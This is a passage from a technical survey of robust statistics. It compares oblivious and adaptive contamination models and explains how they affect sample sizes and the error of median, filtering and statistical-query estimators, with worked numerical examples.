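The names are not standard. Hopkins's lecture notes say that strong contamination is "also known as Huber contamination", and call Huber's actual model the additive mixture model. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) calls the strong adversary the adaptive adversary, and Vallinayagam and colleagues call the model adaptive total variation contamination. The meaning of "oblivious" also varies. Hopkins uses it for an adversary who looks at each point separately before deciding whether to corrupt it, while Canonne and colleagues use it for one who fixes the outliers and their positions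 before seeing anything. A reader who meets a theorem about "Huber contamination" should check whether the adversary can see the sample and whether it can choose which points to remove.

### How a strong adversary imitates a weaker one

Huber's model is a special case of total variation contamination, which is itself only approximately a special case of strong contamination. The second relationship is approximate because strong contamination fixes the maximum number of corrupted samples, while under total variation contamination that number is random.

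Let D′ be a distribution within total variation distance ε of D. By the coupling definition of that distance, we can draw a pair (X, Y) so that X has distribution D, Y has distribution D′, and X and Y differ with probability at most ε. The strong adversary uses this coupling as follows.

1. It reads the clean points X₁, …, Xₙ.
2. For each Xᵢ, it draws a partner Yᵢ from the distribution that the coupling gives to Y when X = Xᵢ. The partners Y₁, …, Yₙ are then independent draws from D′.
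3. Wherever Yᵢ differs from Xᵢ, it replaces Xᵢ with Yᵢ, and it stops if it runs out of budget.

If the budget suffices, the algorithm receives exactly the data that the oblivious adversary would have produced. Let K be the number of pairs that differ, and give the strong adversary a slightly larger fraction ε′. Then for any algorithm and any definition of failure,

P(failure on draws from D′) ≤ P(failure under strong contamination ε′) + P(K > ε′n).

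The adversary needs the extra budget because K is random. With n = 1,000 and pairs that differ with probability 0.05, K has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7. An adversary limited to 50 changes would have too few in about 46% of samples. With ε′ = 0.07, that falls to about 0.2%, and with ε′ = 0.10, to fewer than one in a billion. Hopkins's proof uses a factor of two, and Vallinayagam and colleagues show that any fixed factor above 1 is enough once n is a large enough multiple of 1/ε. With a million points, K has a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of about 218, so ε′ = 0.051 is ample.

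An adversary that keeps the original ε still comes close, falling short by fewer than three replacements on average in the 1,000-point example. Blanc and Valiant therefore leave ε unchanged and run the algorithm on a small random subsample, which is unlikely to contain any point the adversary failed to replace. The original nasty noise model needs no adjustment because its random budget can match K exactly.

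By the same coupling argument, an adaptive adversary that can only add points can imitate Huber contamination, and one that can only remove points can imitate oblivious removal, again with a slightly larger ε. Malicious noise includes Huber contamination exactly, since the adversary can ignore what it sees and fill each slot with a draw from E.

But reading the sample and choosing which points to remove are separate powers, so the models can't all be ranked in a single order of strength. Total variation contamination can eliminate a rare outcome, which no add-only adversary can do. But an adaptive add-only adversary who reads 950 fair tosses and adds 50 more can make the number of heads exactly 500 in about 90% of samples. Under total variation contamination the data are independent draws, so there are exactly 500 heads at most 2.5% of the time.

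### Why the median survives

An adversary who changes εn points can change the number of points in any region by at most εn, even after reading the data, and this limit is enough to protect the median.

Take 1,001 clean values and sort them as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x₁₀₀₁, so that the clean median is x₅₀₁. The adversary replaces 50 of them with anything at all. Of the 551 clean values up to and including x₅₅₁, at least 501 survive. The corrupted data therefore contain at least 501 values no larger than x₅₅₁, so their median, which is the 501st smallest value, is at most x₅₅₁. Counting down from the top in the same way shows that it is at least x₄₅₁. Hence

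x₄₅₁ ≤ corrupted median ≤ x₅₅₁

for every choice of the 50 points and every choice of their replacements.

It remains to show that x₄₅₁ and x₅₅₁ are close to the true centre. They come from the clean sample, so ordinary sampling theory applies to them, and they lie near the 45th and 55th percentiles of D. For a normal distribution these are 0.126σ below and above μ, the same limit as under total variation contamination. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives the general result for ε below 1/3. With probability at least 1 − τ, where τ is not extremely small, the error of the median is at most a constant times

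(ε + √(log(1/τ)/n))σ.

Seeing the sample helps the adversary a little. With 1,001 normal values and ε = 5%, an oblivious adversary who always pushes the median upwards causes an average error of about 0.13σ. A strong adversary first checks which way the clean sample errs and then pushes further in that direction, which raises the average error to about 0.16σ. The difference is similar in size to the ordinary sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows, to about 0.003σ with 100,000 points.

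The counting argument also applies to the Tukey median, which depends only on the share of the data on either side of each plane. Kamath gives the median's error under strong contamination as order √(d/n) + ε for ε below 1/4.

### Estimators built from bounded averages

Some algorithms are far more sensitive. Blanc, Lange and colleagues describe one that answers "yes" if the number of heads in the sample is a multiple of 100, and "no" otherwise. In a million fair tosses the number of heads varies by about 500 either way, so the answer is "yes" about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary with a small ε can bias the coin, but this barely changes the 1%. A strong adversary can always force a "yes" by changing at most 50 tosses, or a "no" by changing at most one.

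The median is safe because it depends on the fraction of the data below each value, and it changes only slightly when those fractions do. Each fraction is an average of zeros and ones, and the average of any function with values between 0 and 1 is just as hard to change.

A test between two known distributions P and Q can use the same principle. The likelihood ratio test gives each point x the score log(p(x)/q(x)) and adds up the scores. Huber's robust version replaces any score above an upper limit with that limit, and any score below a lower limit with that lower limit. If the limits are a distance Δ apart, a strong adversary can change the total by at most εnΔ.

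Vallinayagam and colleagues show that, for this problem, an oblivious adversary with a slightly larger ε can do at least as much damage as one who sees the sample. Its worst strategy turns points with the highest score into points with the lowest, so each replacement lowers the score by the full Δ. With the larger ε, it will very probably make at least εn such replacements in a large enough sample. A test designed to withstand this oblivious adversary therefore withstands the strong one too.

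Blanc, Lange and colleagues extend the idea to a broad class called statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm receives only averages of bounded functions of the data, never individual data points. Each average is accurate only to within a set tolerance, and the choice of function can depend on earlier answers. Given a large sample of coin tosses, the algorithm can determine that about half are heads, but not whether the number of heads is a multiple of 100. They prove that, under all the standard types of corruption, these algorithms behave in nearly the same way against adaptive adversaries as against oblivious ones. As far as they knew in 2022, every statistical algorithm with a proven guarantee against adversarial noise could be written in this form, although for some tasks an adaptive adversary still forces the analyst to collect more data.

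## What the stronger models cost in samples

Estimators built from bounded averages, such as the median, lose little accuracy when the adversary can see the sample. Other statistics compare data points in pairs, so each point belongs to n − 1 pairs. An adversary who has seen the other points can choose a corrupted point that shifts all of its comparisons in the same direction.

### Testing whether a mean is zero

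Suppose an analyst has clean samples from N(μ, I) in d dimensions and wants to know whether μ is zero or has length at least α. Engineers face this problem when they look for a faint signal in noise. Up to constants, the test takes about √d/α² samples, while estimating μ to within α takes about d/α². With d = 10,000 and α = 0.5, that is 400 samples instead of 40,000.

The simplest test adds up all the points and looks at the squared length of the sum, which is

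Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ‖² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Xᵢ·Xⱼ.

The squared length of the sum of the samples equals the sum of their squared lengths plus the dot products Xᵢ·Xⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum is about nd whether or not μ is zero. A dot product is positive when two points lie in similar directions, and it averages 0 if μ is zero and α² if μ has length α, so a nonzero mean raises the total by about α²n². With n = 1,600 and d = 10,000, the total is about 16,000,000 when the mean is zero, give or take 226,000, and a mean of length 0.5 raises it by 640,000. A cut-off halfway between the two expected totals gives the right answer more than 90% of the time in both cases.

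A single extra point can make this test fail. Even when μ is zero, the 1,600 clean points have a sum of length about 4,000, in a random direction. An adversary who has seen them adds a point of ordinary length, 100, in that same direction. This raises the squared length of the sum by 2 × 100 × 4,000 = 800,000, on top of the 10,000 that any point of this length contributes by itself. The test then wrongly indicates that the mean is nonzero. When the mean really is nonzero, adding a point in the opposite direction to the sum keeps the test from detecting it.

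A point fixed in advance does much less harm. If μ is zero, the clean points' sum falls in a direction unrelated to that point, so the squared length typically changes by only about 8,000. According to Canonne and colleagues, the correlation between the outliers' sum and the clean points' sum is about 1/√d for an oblivious adversary and can be as large as 1 for an adaptive one.

The analyst can catch this attack because the added point lies 100 standard deviations out along the direction of the sum. The adversary can do better with many outliers that each lean only slightly towards the sum. If each leans by one standard deviation, which is normal for a clean point, its dot product with the sum is about √(nd), and εn such outliers raise the squared length by about 2εn√(nd). To keep this below the signal, α²n², the analyst needs n to be at least of order dε²/α⁴.

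Up to logarithmic factors, this is the true price. Canonne and colleagues derive from earlier work by Shyam Narayanan, one of their number, that the test needs

max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴)

samples against an adaptive adversary. A test that achieves this searches for a set of (1 − ε)n points in which no small group is longer, or more closely aligned with the rest, than a group of clean points would be. It then applies the length test to that set.

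If the adversary must choose the outliers before the clean points exist, the requirement falls to

max(√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)).

An oblivious adversary still has two attacks. It can point all the outliers the same way to make their sum very long, or, because it knows μ, it can point them away from μ to cancel part of the signal. The test of Canonne and colleagues detects cancellation by the extra variance it causes along the direction of the total.

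Outliers that all point the same way are hard to remove. An analyst who inspects the whole dataset and deletes suspicious groups will also delete some clean points, and the outliers will affect which ones. The remaining clean points then lose their independence from the outliers, and that independence was the whole advantage of facing an oblivious adversary. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data in two. They use one part to find suspicious directions, and in the other part they delete only points that lie further out in those directions than any clean point is likely to lie.

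With d = 1,000,000 and α = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two formulas give the following sample sizes.

| ε | Outliers chosen in advance | Outliers chosen after seeing the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1,250,000 | 25,000,000 |

The two columns diverge once ε exceeds about α/d^(1/4), here 0.3%. Both formulas require ε to be somewhat smaller than α, because otherwise corruption can imitate or hide the mean however much data there is. Canonne and colleagues also show that the adaptive requirement is the same for an adversary who can only add points, so the difference comes from the adversary seeing the sample, not from choosing which points to remove. Estimating μ to within 0.1 takes about 100 million points against either adversary.

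### Counting by repeats

Blanc and Valiant give an example in which the adversary can only remove points. The task is to estimate how many values a uniform distribution can take. A biologist might estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by photographing fish at random and counting how often the same fish appears twice.

10,000 photographs form about 50 million pairs. In a population of 1,000,000 fish, each pair matches with probability one in a million, so about 50 pairs match. A biologist who doesn't know the population size can estimate it by dividing 50 million by the number of matches. For k fish, the first few matches take only about √k photographs.

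An adversary who sees the photographs can delete one from each matching pair. That takes about 50 deletions, or 0.5% of the data, and leaves no sign that the lake is finite.

An oblivious adversary cannot do this. It can make some fish less likely to appear in the data, or exclude them altogether, but this can only make matches more frequent. The chance that two photographs match is the sum of the squares of the fishes' probabilities, which is smallest when all k fish are equally likely, as they were to begin with. Selective removal can't make matches much more frequent, because no fish's probability can rise above 1/((1 − ε)k), and the chance of a match cannot exceed the largest of these probabilities.

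The adaptive adversary's advantage eventually runs out. The number of matches grows like n²/2k, but the adversary can make only εn deletions, so it can delete every match only while n is below about 2εk. For ε = 1% and a million fish, that limit is 20,000 photographs. With 100,000 photographs there are about 5,000 matching pairs, and 1,000 deletions make the estimate about 30% too high. The analyst still needs a number of photographs proportional to k instead of √k, which is far more for a large population.

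No other method would do better than counting repeats. Suppose every fish has a number between one and a million, and the lake contains either all million fish or a random 100,000 of them. Once the adversary has deleted the repeats, the analyst sees a random list of distinct numbers in both cases. Blanc and Valiant use this argument to prove that every method needs on the order of k draws when the adversary can delete half the sample.

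### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

In both examples, the adaptive adversary increases the required sample size polynomially. Blanc and Valiant prove that the increase is never more than polynomial when the data take finitely many values, whatever the task and the type of corruption. Their proof converts any algorithm that works with n points against an oblivious adversary into one that works against an adaptive adversary. The new algorithm takes a larger dataset of m points, which the adaptive adversary has corrupted, and runs the original algorithm on n of them picked at random.

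The fish example shows why this works. If the biologist takes 1,000,000 photographs, there are about 500,000 matching pairs. An adversary who can delete 0.5% of the photographs, or 5,000, doesn't know which 10,000 the biologist will use. Even by targeting the fish that appear most often, the adversary lowers the expected number of matches in the subsample only from 50 to about 48. Subsampling breaks up the coordination between the corruption and the rest of the data, but it doesn't reduce the share of corrupted points.

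For the general theorem, let r be the number of values that a given point can have after corruption, and let τ be the accuracy wanted. If m is at least of order

n⁴(ln r)²/τ⁴,

then the algorithm's worst-case probability of failure against the adaptive adversary, after subsampling, is within τ of its worst-case probability of failure against the oblivious one. The same holds for any other property of the output. A fast algorithm also stays fast, apart from the polynomial increase in data.

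Blanc and Valiant prove this by showing that a subsample of adaptively corrupted data is always within total variation distance τ of what some random choice among oblivious adversaries would produce. An algorithm that withstands every oblivious adversary also withstands a random choice among them. The random choice is needed because a single oblivious adversary can't always imitate an adaptive one, even after subsampling. For example, suppose an adaptive adversary turns fair coin tosses into all heads or all tails, with equal probability. No single oblivious adversary produces this pattern, even in a subsample, but a random choice between one that always produces heads and one that always produces tails does.

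To find the right random choice, they imagine revealing a small random part of the corrupted data. In the coin example, one toss reveals whether the adversary chose heads or tails. The other tosses are then certain, and therefore trivially independent. In general, revealing at most on the order of n² ln r/τ² points is enough to make n other randomly chosen points almost independent.

The size m has to be so large because the revealed points must carry little information about a typical remaining point. When they are a tiny fraction of m, the distribution of that remaining point stays close to one that an oblivious adversary could have produced from D. If an analyst knew the whole corrupted dataset, they could treat the subsample as nearly independent draws from a known list of m values, and such a list can be very far from any distribution that the oblivious adversary could produce.

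The bound is too large to use in practice. For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and r = 2, it comes to about 500 billion points, ignoring the constant. The fish example shows that some tasks require about n² points, so the best exponent for the general theorem lies between 2 and 4. Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured the theorem in 2022 and proved it for added points. They also showed that if any method can match an algorithm's oblivious performance using m adaptively corrupted points, subsampling can do so from a dataset of order m².

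Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who are unsure which contamination model applies should try subsampling. This seems sensible for an algorithm that may be sensitive to coordinated corruption. For example, Blanc, Lange and colleagues mention a method for choosing the relevant variables in a regression that often fails when the adversary sees the data before adding points, but succeeds when the adversary doesn't. Subsampling would fix this. For the median, which already withstands an adaptive adversary, subsampling would waste data. Computing the median from 10,000 of a million points would make its sampling error ten times larger.

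How much r matters depends on the type of corruption. If the adversary can only delete points or flip yes-or-no labels, r is 2, however many values the data can take. If it can replace a point with any possible value, r is the number of possible values. For d coordinates stored with b bits each, r is 2^(bd), but its natural logarithm is only about 0.7bd.

Subsampling cannot avoid this dependence entirely. Blanc, Lange and colleagues describe an algorithm that checks whether every point it receives has a close lookalike among the others. Random points in a high-dimensional space almost never do. An adversary who has seen the clean points can add new ones that each resemble many of them, so even a random subsample contains many lookalikes. For this algorithm, subsampling fails unless m is at least of order n ln r/(ln n)².

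### Learning a whole distribution

If the number of possible values is infinite, the theorem gives no guarantee, and an adaptive adversary can make a solvable task impossible. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) prove this for the task of learning D itself in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*. The analyst knows that D belongs to some class of distributions and has to return a distribution close to D in total variation distance. A class is learnable if, for any desired accuracy, some finite number of clean samples is enough, whichever member of the class D is. When a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, the definition also allows an additional error of up to a fixed multiple of ε.

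The work builds on an earlier separation between adding and removing points. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) showed that every learnable class remains learnable under Huber contamination. Their algorithm runs the ordinary learner on every subset of the data of a suitable size, at least one of which contains no outliers, and then uses the data to choose the best of the resulting candidates. This takes far too long to be practical.

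Removal is different, because Ben-David and colleagues constructed a learnable class that an oblivious adversary can make unlearnable by removing points. Each distribution in the class has a finite set B of whole numbers. In a typical distribution, 90% of draws might be a fixed point that carries no information, 9.9% random elements of B, and 0.1% a label that identifies B. A learner only has to see the label once, which takes a few thousand draws.

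An adversary who can remove 0.1% of the probability removes the label. The learner then has to work out B from its elements, and B may be so large that no number appears twice in the sample. As with the fish, the learner cannot tell whether the numbers come from all of B or from a random half of it. The two possibilities are about 0.05 apart in total variation distance, so the learner must err by about 0.025 on one of them, 25 times the fraction removed. Other members of the class have even rarer labels relative to the elements of B, so their ratio can be as large as we like.

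Lechner and colleagues show that an adversary who can only add points can do the same damage to this class if it sees the sample first. It cannot hide the true label, so it adds a false one. If the true set is B, the adversary picks a random half of B that contains every number in the sample, and adds the label for that half. If the true set is itself such a half, the adversary adds the label for B. In both cases the data contain both labels, and every number in the sample belongs to both sets. An oblivious adversary would have to choose the false half before the draws, so about half of the numbers would fall outside it and the learner could reject it.

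This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because their sample size depends on r. Each label has to identify a set, and a million whole numbers have 2^1,000,000 subsets, so ln r is about 700,000. For numbers up to any fixed limit, the theorem gives a sufficient finite sample size. That size grows with the limit, and the class of Lechner and colleagues has no limit, so no single sample size works for all of its members.

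Data stored on a computer always have finitely many possible values, and Lechner and colleagues call their own problem "somewhat contrived". The result matters mainly because it shows that every defence, with or without subsampling, must depend to some extent on the size of the domain. It also shows that learning distributions is more fragile than learning rules that label examples. According to Blanc, Huang and colleagues, any learnable class of such rules remains learnable under nasty noise if running time is ignored.

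### Choosing between two known distributions

Seeing the sample helps the adversary much less when the analyst only has to decide whether the data come from P or from Q, both of them known. Vallinayagam and colleagues compare all the main contamination models on this task. With clean data, the number of samples needed is of order 1/H², where

H² = Σₓ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

is the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q. Under Huber, total variation or subtractive contamination, the adversary moves the two distributions as close together as its powers allow, and the same formula then applies to the resulting pair.

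One of their examples has three outcomes, A, B and C. C has probability two in a million under P and never occurs under Q. A and B each have probability one half under Q, and under P their probabilities differ from one half by about one part in 100,000. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following sample sizes, up to constants.

| Contamination | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| None | 500,000 |
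| Removing 1 point in a million | 1 million |
| Adding 1 point in a million | 6 million |
| Replacing 0.9 points in a million | 100 million |
| Replacing 1 point in a million | 16 billion |
| Adding 2 points in a million | 16 billion |

With clean data, the analyst can tell P from Q by waiting for a C. An adversary who can replace one point in a million can make C equally common under both, by removing half of the Cs under P and inserting as many under Q. The analyst then has to rely on the tiny differences in how often A and B occur. If the adversary can replace only 0.9 points in a million, C remains slightly more common under P, and that small difference is far more informative than A and B.

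The last two rows of the table illustrate a general result. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, for every P and Q, total variation contamination at ε requires at most a constant factor more samples than Huber contamination at 2ε or subtractive contamination at slightly more than 2ε. The factor of two is the best possible, and the models differ by the same factor for the mean of a normal distribution when ε is small.

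An oblivious adversary with a slightly larger ε can do as much damage as one who sees the sample. So if the number of samples needed changes smoothly with ε, an adaptive adversary increases it only slightly. But if that number jumps, as it does in the table, even a small increase in ε can raise it sharply, so an adaptive adversary may require many more samples than an oblivious one at the same ε.

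These jumps are large only when ε is very small. If P and Q are at total variation distance δ, and ε is at most δ/4, the number of samples needed is always between the orders of 1/δ and 1/δ². Changing the model, or changing ε within that range, can therefore multiply the number of samples by at most about 1/δ, which is no more than 1/(4ε). For ε = 1%, the limit is a factor of 25, ignoring constants.

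A test of whether a normal mean μ is zero is harder to protect against corruption because the direction of μ is unknown. The analyst therefore cannot score each point separately and has to compare the points with one another.

### Keeping the data secret

An adversary who cannot see the data must be oblivious, so these results bear on whether secrecy is a useful defence. Canonne and colleagues conclude from their separation that keeping training data secret is a "potential (partial) defense" against data poisoning. Blanc and Valiant conclude nearly the opposite from their theorem, that hiding a dataset makes it little more robust than publishing it.

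The two remarks are compatible because Blanc and Valiant ignore polynomial factors in the sample size. Subsampling can make up for a lack of secrecy if the analyst can collect as much data as needed, but not if the dataset is fixed. In the earlier table for mean testing with 5% contamination, 2 million points would be enough if the dataset were secret but far too few if it were public.

Even so, hiding the data from the adversary is a weak defence. It does not change the order of the sample size needed to estimate a normal mean. It can reduce the sample size needed to test one, but Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that this reduction disappears if the test has to run in polynomial time. An adversary can also ruin a sample mean without seeing any of the data.

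Partial secrecy may give no protection. To attack the length test, the adversary needs only the direction of the points' sum, not the individual points. An analyst who keeps 1,600 records private but publishes their average therefore reveals enough for the adversary to place the extra point.

With subsampling, the dataset can be public, but the adversary must not know which points the algorithm will use until the corruption is finished. An adversary that knew the selection in advance could concentrate all its changes on those points. In a dataset of m = 1,000,000 points with ε = 1%, it may change 10,000 points, enough to replace every point in a subsample of 10,000.

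## What the stronger models cost fast algorithms

With enough data, the Tukey median estimates a normal mean with an error of order ε under every model, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Polynomial-time algorithms can match this error if the adversary can only add points, but if it can also remove them, the best known ones have an error of order ε√log(1/ε). There is good evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm does better.

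### Looking for too much variance

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain the calculation behind the fast estimators. A fraction ε of outliers at distance t from μ, all in the same direction, shifts the mean by εt and raises the variance in that direction by about εt². To shift the mean by δ, the outliers must therefore raise the variance by about δ²/ε. Clean data from N(μ, I) have variance 1 in every direction, so added outliers that shift the mean substantially also raise the variance noticeably above 1.

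In the earlier attack in 10,000 dimensions, 1% of the points are shifted by half a unit in every coordinate. This moves the mean by 0.5 and raises the variance along the diagonal from 1 to about 26. In a clean sample of a million points, no direction would have a variance much above 1.21 by chance.

The computer can find this direction without trying every one, by computing the covariance matrix of the data and multiplying a random vector by it several times. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector that lies along the diagonal by a factor of about 26, and the other parts by at most about 1.2. After four or five multiplications, the vector points almost exactly along the diagonal.

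The estimator, called a filter, repeats three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is close to 1, stop and return the average of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction, remove those in the part of the tail that holds far more points than a normal distribution would put there, and go back to step 1.

For example, only about one clean point in 16,000 lies more than 4 standard deviations from the mean. If 1% of the data lies that far out, nearly all of those points are outliers, and the filter can delete the whole group. Each deletion also removes a few inliers, but as long as the filter removes more outliers than inliers, it removes at most εn inliers in total.

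The filter need not find every outlier. Outliers at distance √d in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean points, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that once the largest variance is down to 1 + λ, the average is within the order of

δ₀ + √(ελ)

of μ, where δ₀ is the most that deleting a fraction ε of the clean sample can move its mean. For normal data and a large sample, δ₀ is of order ε√log(1/ε), and so is the filter's final error. This holds even under strong contamination, because the proof allows any choice of points to remove and any replacements.

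### How removal hides outliers

When an adversary removes points from the tail, the variance falls, so the adversary can add outliers without raising it above its original value. Suppose the clean distribution is N(0, I). The adversary picks a direction v and looks at each point's coordinate x along v. If x is above 2.33, which puts it in the top 1%, the adversary changes it to −x.

Since (−x)² = x², the second moment about zero is still exactly 1, but the mean along v moves by 0.053. Half of that shift comes from removing the top tail and half from doubling the bottom tail. The variance along v is now 1 − 0.053² = 0.997, and nothing has changed at right angles to v. The filter detects no excess variance, so it removes nothing and returns an average that is off by 0.053. The smallest error that any estimator can guarantee at ε = 1% is 0.025, and an analyst who knew v could reach it by taking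 the median along v.

Either half of the attack alone would detectably change the variance along v. Deleting the top 1% would lower it to 0.94, and adding the mirror images without deleting anything would raise it to 1.06. Together, the two changes cancel. The rule for flipping a point depends only on that point, so the adversary doesn't need to see the sample, and total variation contamination is enough.

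Flipping the top ε of a normal distribution moves its mean by 2φ(z), where z is the cutoff and φ the standard normal density.

| ε | Smallest error any estimator can guarantee | Shift from flipping the top ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.253 | 0.351 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.0251 | 0.0533 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.00251 | 0.00673 | 2.7 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0000025 | 0.0000099 | 3.9 |

For small ε the shift is roughly 2ε√(2 log(1/ε)), while the limit is about 2.5ε. Their ratio grows without bound as ε shrinks, but so slowly that it is still below 4 when one point in a million is corrupt. At the error rates that motivate most of the theory, this attack roughly doubles the error.

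### Reaching order ε when points are only added

An adversary who can only add points cannot delete clean samples to offset the variance its outliers add. To shift the mean by 10ε, the outliers must raise the variance by about 100ε. An algorithm that reduced the excess variance to order ε in every direction would therefore have an error of order ε.

A filter that examines one direction at a time cannot get that far. In any given direction, about 1% of inliers lie more than 2.6 standard deviations from the mean. If outliers make up 1% of the data and lie at about that distance, deleting them means deleting a similar number of inliers. An algorithm that deletes a fraction ε of the inliers from the tails does the same damage as an adversary who removes them. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues keep the loss of inliers to a fraction of order ε/log(1/ε).

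They manage this by examining about log(1/ε) perpendicular directions at once. Suppose the variance is too high by 4ε in each of ten directions. The outliers' squared distance from μ within those ten directions must average at least 40, however the adversary arranges them. A clean point's squared distance averages 10 and exceeds 40 only about once in 60,000 draws. But in a single direction, outliers about two standard deviations from μ could produce the same 4ε excess, and nearly 5% of clean points lie further away than that.

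The filter stops when only about log(1/ε) directions of excess variance are left. In all the other directions, the average is accurate enough. In the space spanned by the remaining directions, the algorithm takes medians along a dense set of directions and combines them. The size of this set is exponential in the dimension of the space, but because that dimension is only about log(1/ε), the size is polynomial in 1/ε. The total running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. If the covariance is also unknown, the algorithm still reaches error of order ε, but its running time grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

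The adversary in this theorem may read the clean sample before adding points. So when a fast algorithm estimates a normal mean, its error rises because the adversary can remove points, not because it can see the sample. Seeing the sample does make the problem harder when the task is to test whether the mean is zero.

The 2017 algorithm was a proof of principle, since its guarantee requires on the order of d⁶/ε² points, ignoring logarithms, or 10¹⁶ for d = 100 and ε = 1%. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) reduced this under Huber contamination to about d/ε², or a million points, with a running time close to the time it takes to read the data. Their algorithm picks directions at random, favouring those with high variance. When one direction has much higher variance than the others, the random choices nearly coincide,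 so the algorithm sets that direction aside and handles it separately at the end.

The same work gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear regression under Huber contamination that achieves the optimal order of error when the inputs are normally distributed. The algorithm keeps only the data points whose response falls in a narrow interval. The inputs of the remaining clean points are almost normal, with a mean proportional to the regression coefficients, so the problem becomes estimating a mean. An adversary who knew the interval could put all the outliers in it, so the algorithm chooses it at random.

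### A lower bound for statistical query algorithms

Flipping the top 1% of the normal distribution defeats variance filters, but it leaves the distribution lopsided, with a skewness of about −0.24 along v. An algorithm that also checked third moments could therefore find v. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that a cleverer adversary can defeat such checks too.

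Their theorem is about statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of bounded functions. Estimating such an average to within a tolerance γ takes about 1/γ² samples. Many standard methods can work this way, including filters, moment-based methods and many kinds of local search.

Under total variation contamination, a statistical query algorithm with an error of order ε must either make a number of queries that is exponential in some power of d, or use answers so precise that they require d^k samples, where k grows at least like (log(1/ε))^(1/4). A similar bound applies to any error that is smaller than ε√log(1/ε) by a factor of some power of log(1/ε).

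In the proof, the true mean lies along an unknown direction v. The data are standard normal at right angles to v. Along v, they follow a distribution A that is within ε of N(100ε, 1) but has the same first m moments as N(0, 1). The true mean is 100ε away from zero, but the sample average, the covariances and all other moments up to order m look like those of clean data with mean zero. Adding a suitable polynomial to the central part of the normal density produces such an A, and m can be larger when ε is smaller.

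Moments of order m + 1 can reveal v, but there are about d^(m+1) of them. Trying random directions doesn't help either. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and v is typically about 0.01. The projected data differ from normal data by an amount of order 0.01^(m+1), which is one part in 100 million for m = 3. There are also exponentially many choices of v that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a query that would detect one of them gives almost no information about the others.

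Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also give an algorithm that nearly matches the bound. It achieves O(ε) error by checking all moments up to order about √log(1/ε). If one differs too much from its normal value, the algorithm constructs a polynomial that takes extreme values on many of the outliers and uses it to remove them. Its running time is O(d^(C√log(1/ε))) for some constant C, times a factor that depends only on ε.

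For any fixed ε, this running time is polynomial in d. The lower bound rules out a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, so it describes what happens as ε shrinks. An analyst with 1% contamination faces a milder tradeoff and can either accept an error about twice the minimum or use an algorithm whose running time grows as a higher power of d.

### What the lower bound leaves open

The theorem needs no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it covers only statistical query algorithms. It limits their running time, not the amount of information in the data. An exhaustive search over directions, for example, is a statistical query algorithm that needs only about d/ε² samples but takes exponential time.

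Some algorithms outside this class solve related problems that look hard for statistical query algorithms. These problems are cases of non-Gaussian component analysis, the task of finding the one direction in which data are not normal. If the distribution along that direction takes only discrete values, algorithms based on lattices (regular grids of points) can find the direction with a number of samples proportional to d, however many moments match. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that these methods fail badly once the discrete distribution has a little noise. An adversary who can choose a smooth distribution can therefore defeat them.

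Their own result extends the lower bound to the sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of algorithms that replace a hard search with a large convex optimisation problem. If the first k − 1 moments match, the method needs either about d^(k/2) samples or more than polynomial time. One application is robust mean estimation under total variation contamination.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, proved a lower bound for every test that compares a low-degree polynomial of the data with a threshold. They also found that a bound for one class of algorithms can overstate the number of samples another class needs. When m moments match, the older statistical query bound requires about d^(m/2) samples, but for some distributions a threshold test of slowly growing degree succeeds with about d^(m/4). Even so, the number of samples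 grows as a power of d that rises with m, and no known efficient algorithm avoids this for the smooth distributions that an adversary would choose.

### Where the gap closes

The gap between ε and ε√log(1/ε) exists only when the analyst knows that the clean data are exactly normal, or at least symmetric and similarly well behaved. For thin-tailed data in general, an error of order ε√log(1/ε) is unavoidable anyway. The ordinary filter already achieves this error when the covariance is the identity, so letting the adversary remove clean samples increases a fast algorithm's error by at most a constant factor.

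If the analyst knows only that the variance in every direction is at most 1, the best possible error is of order √ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) show in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that filtering attains this error under strong contamination, with a sampling error close to the best possible. To get the optimal sampling error, they first divide the data at random into a number of groups proportional to εn, average each group, and then filter the averages. Grouping is less accurate for normal data, because the error stays of order √ε. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 at ε = 1%, while filtering the individual points gives about 0.02.

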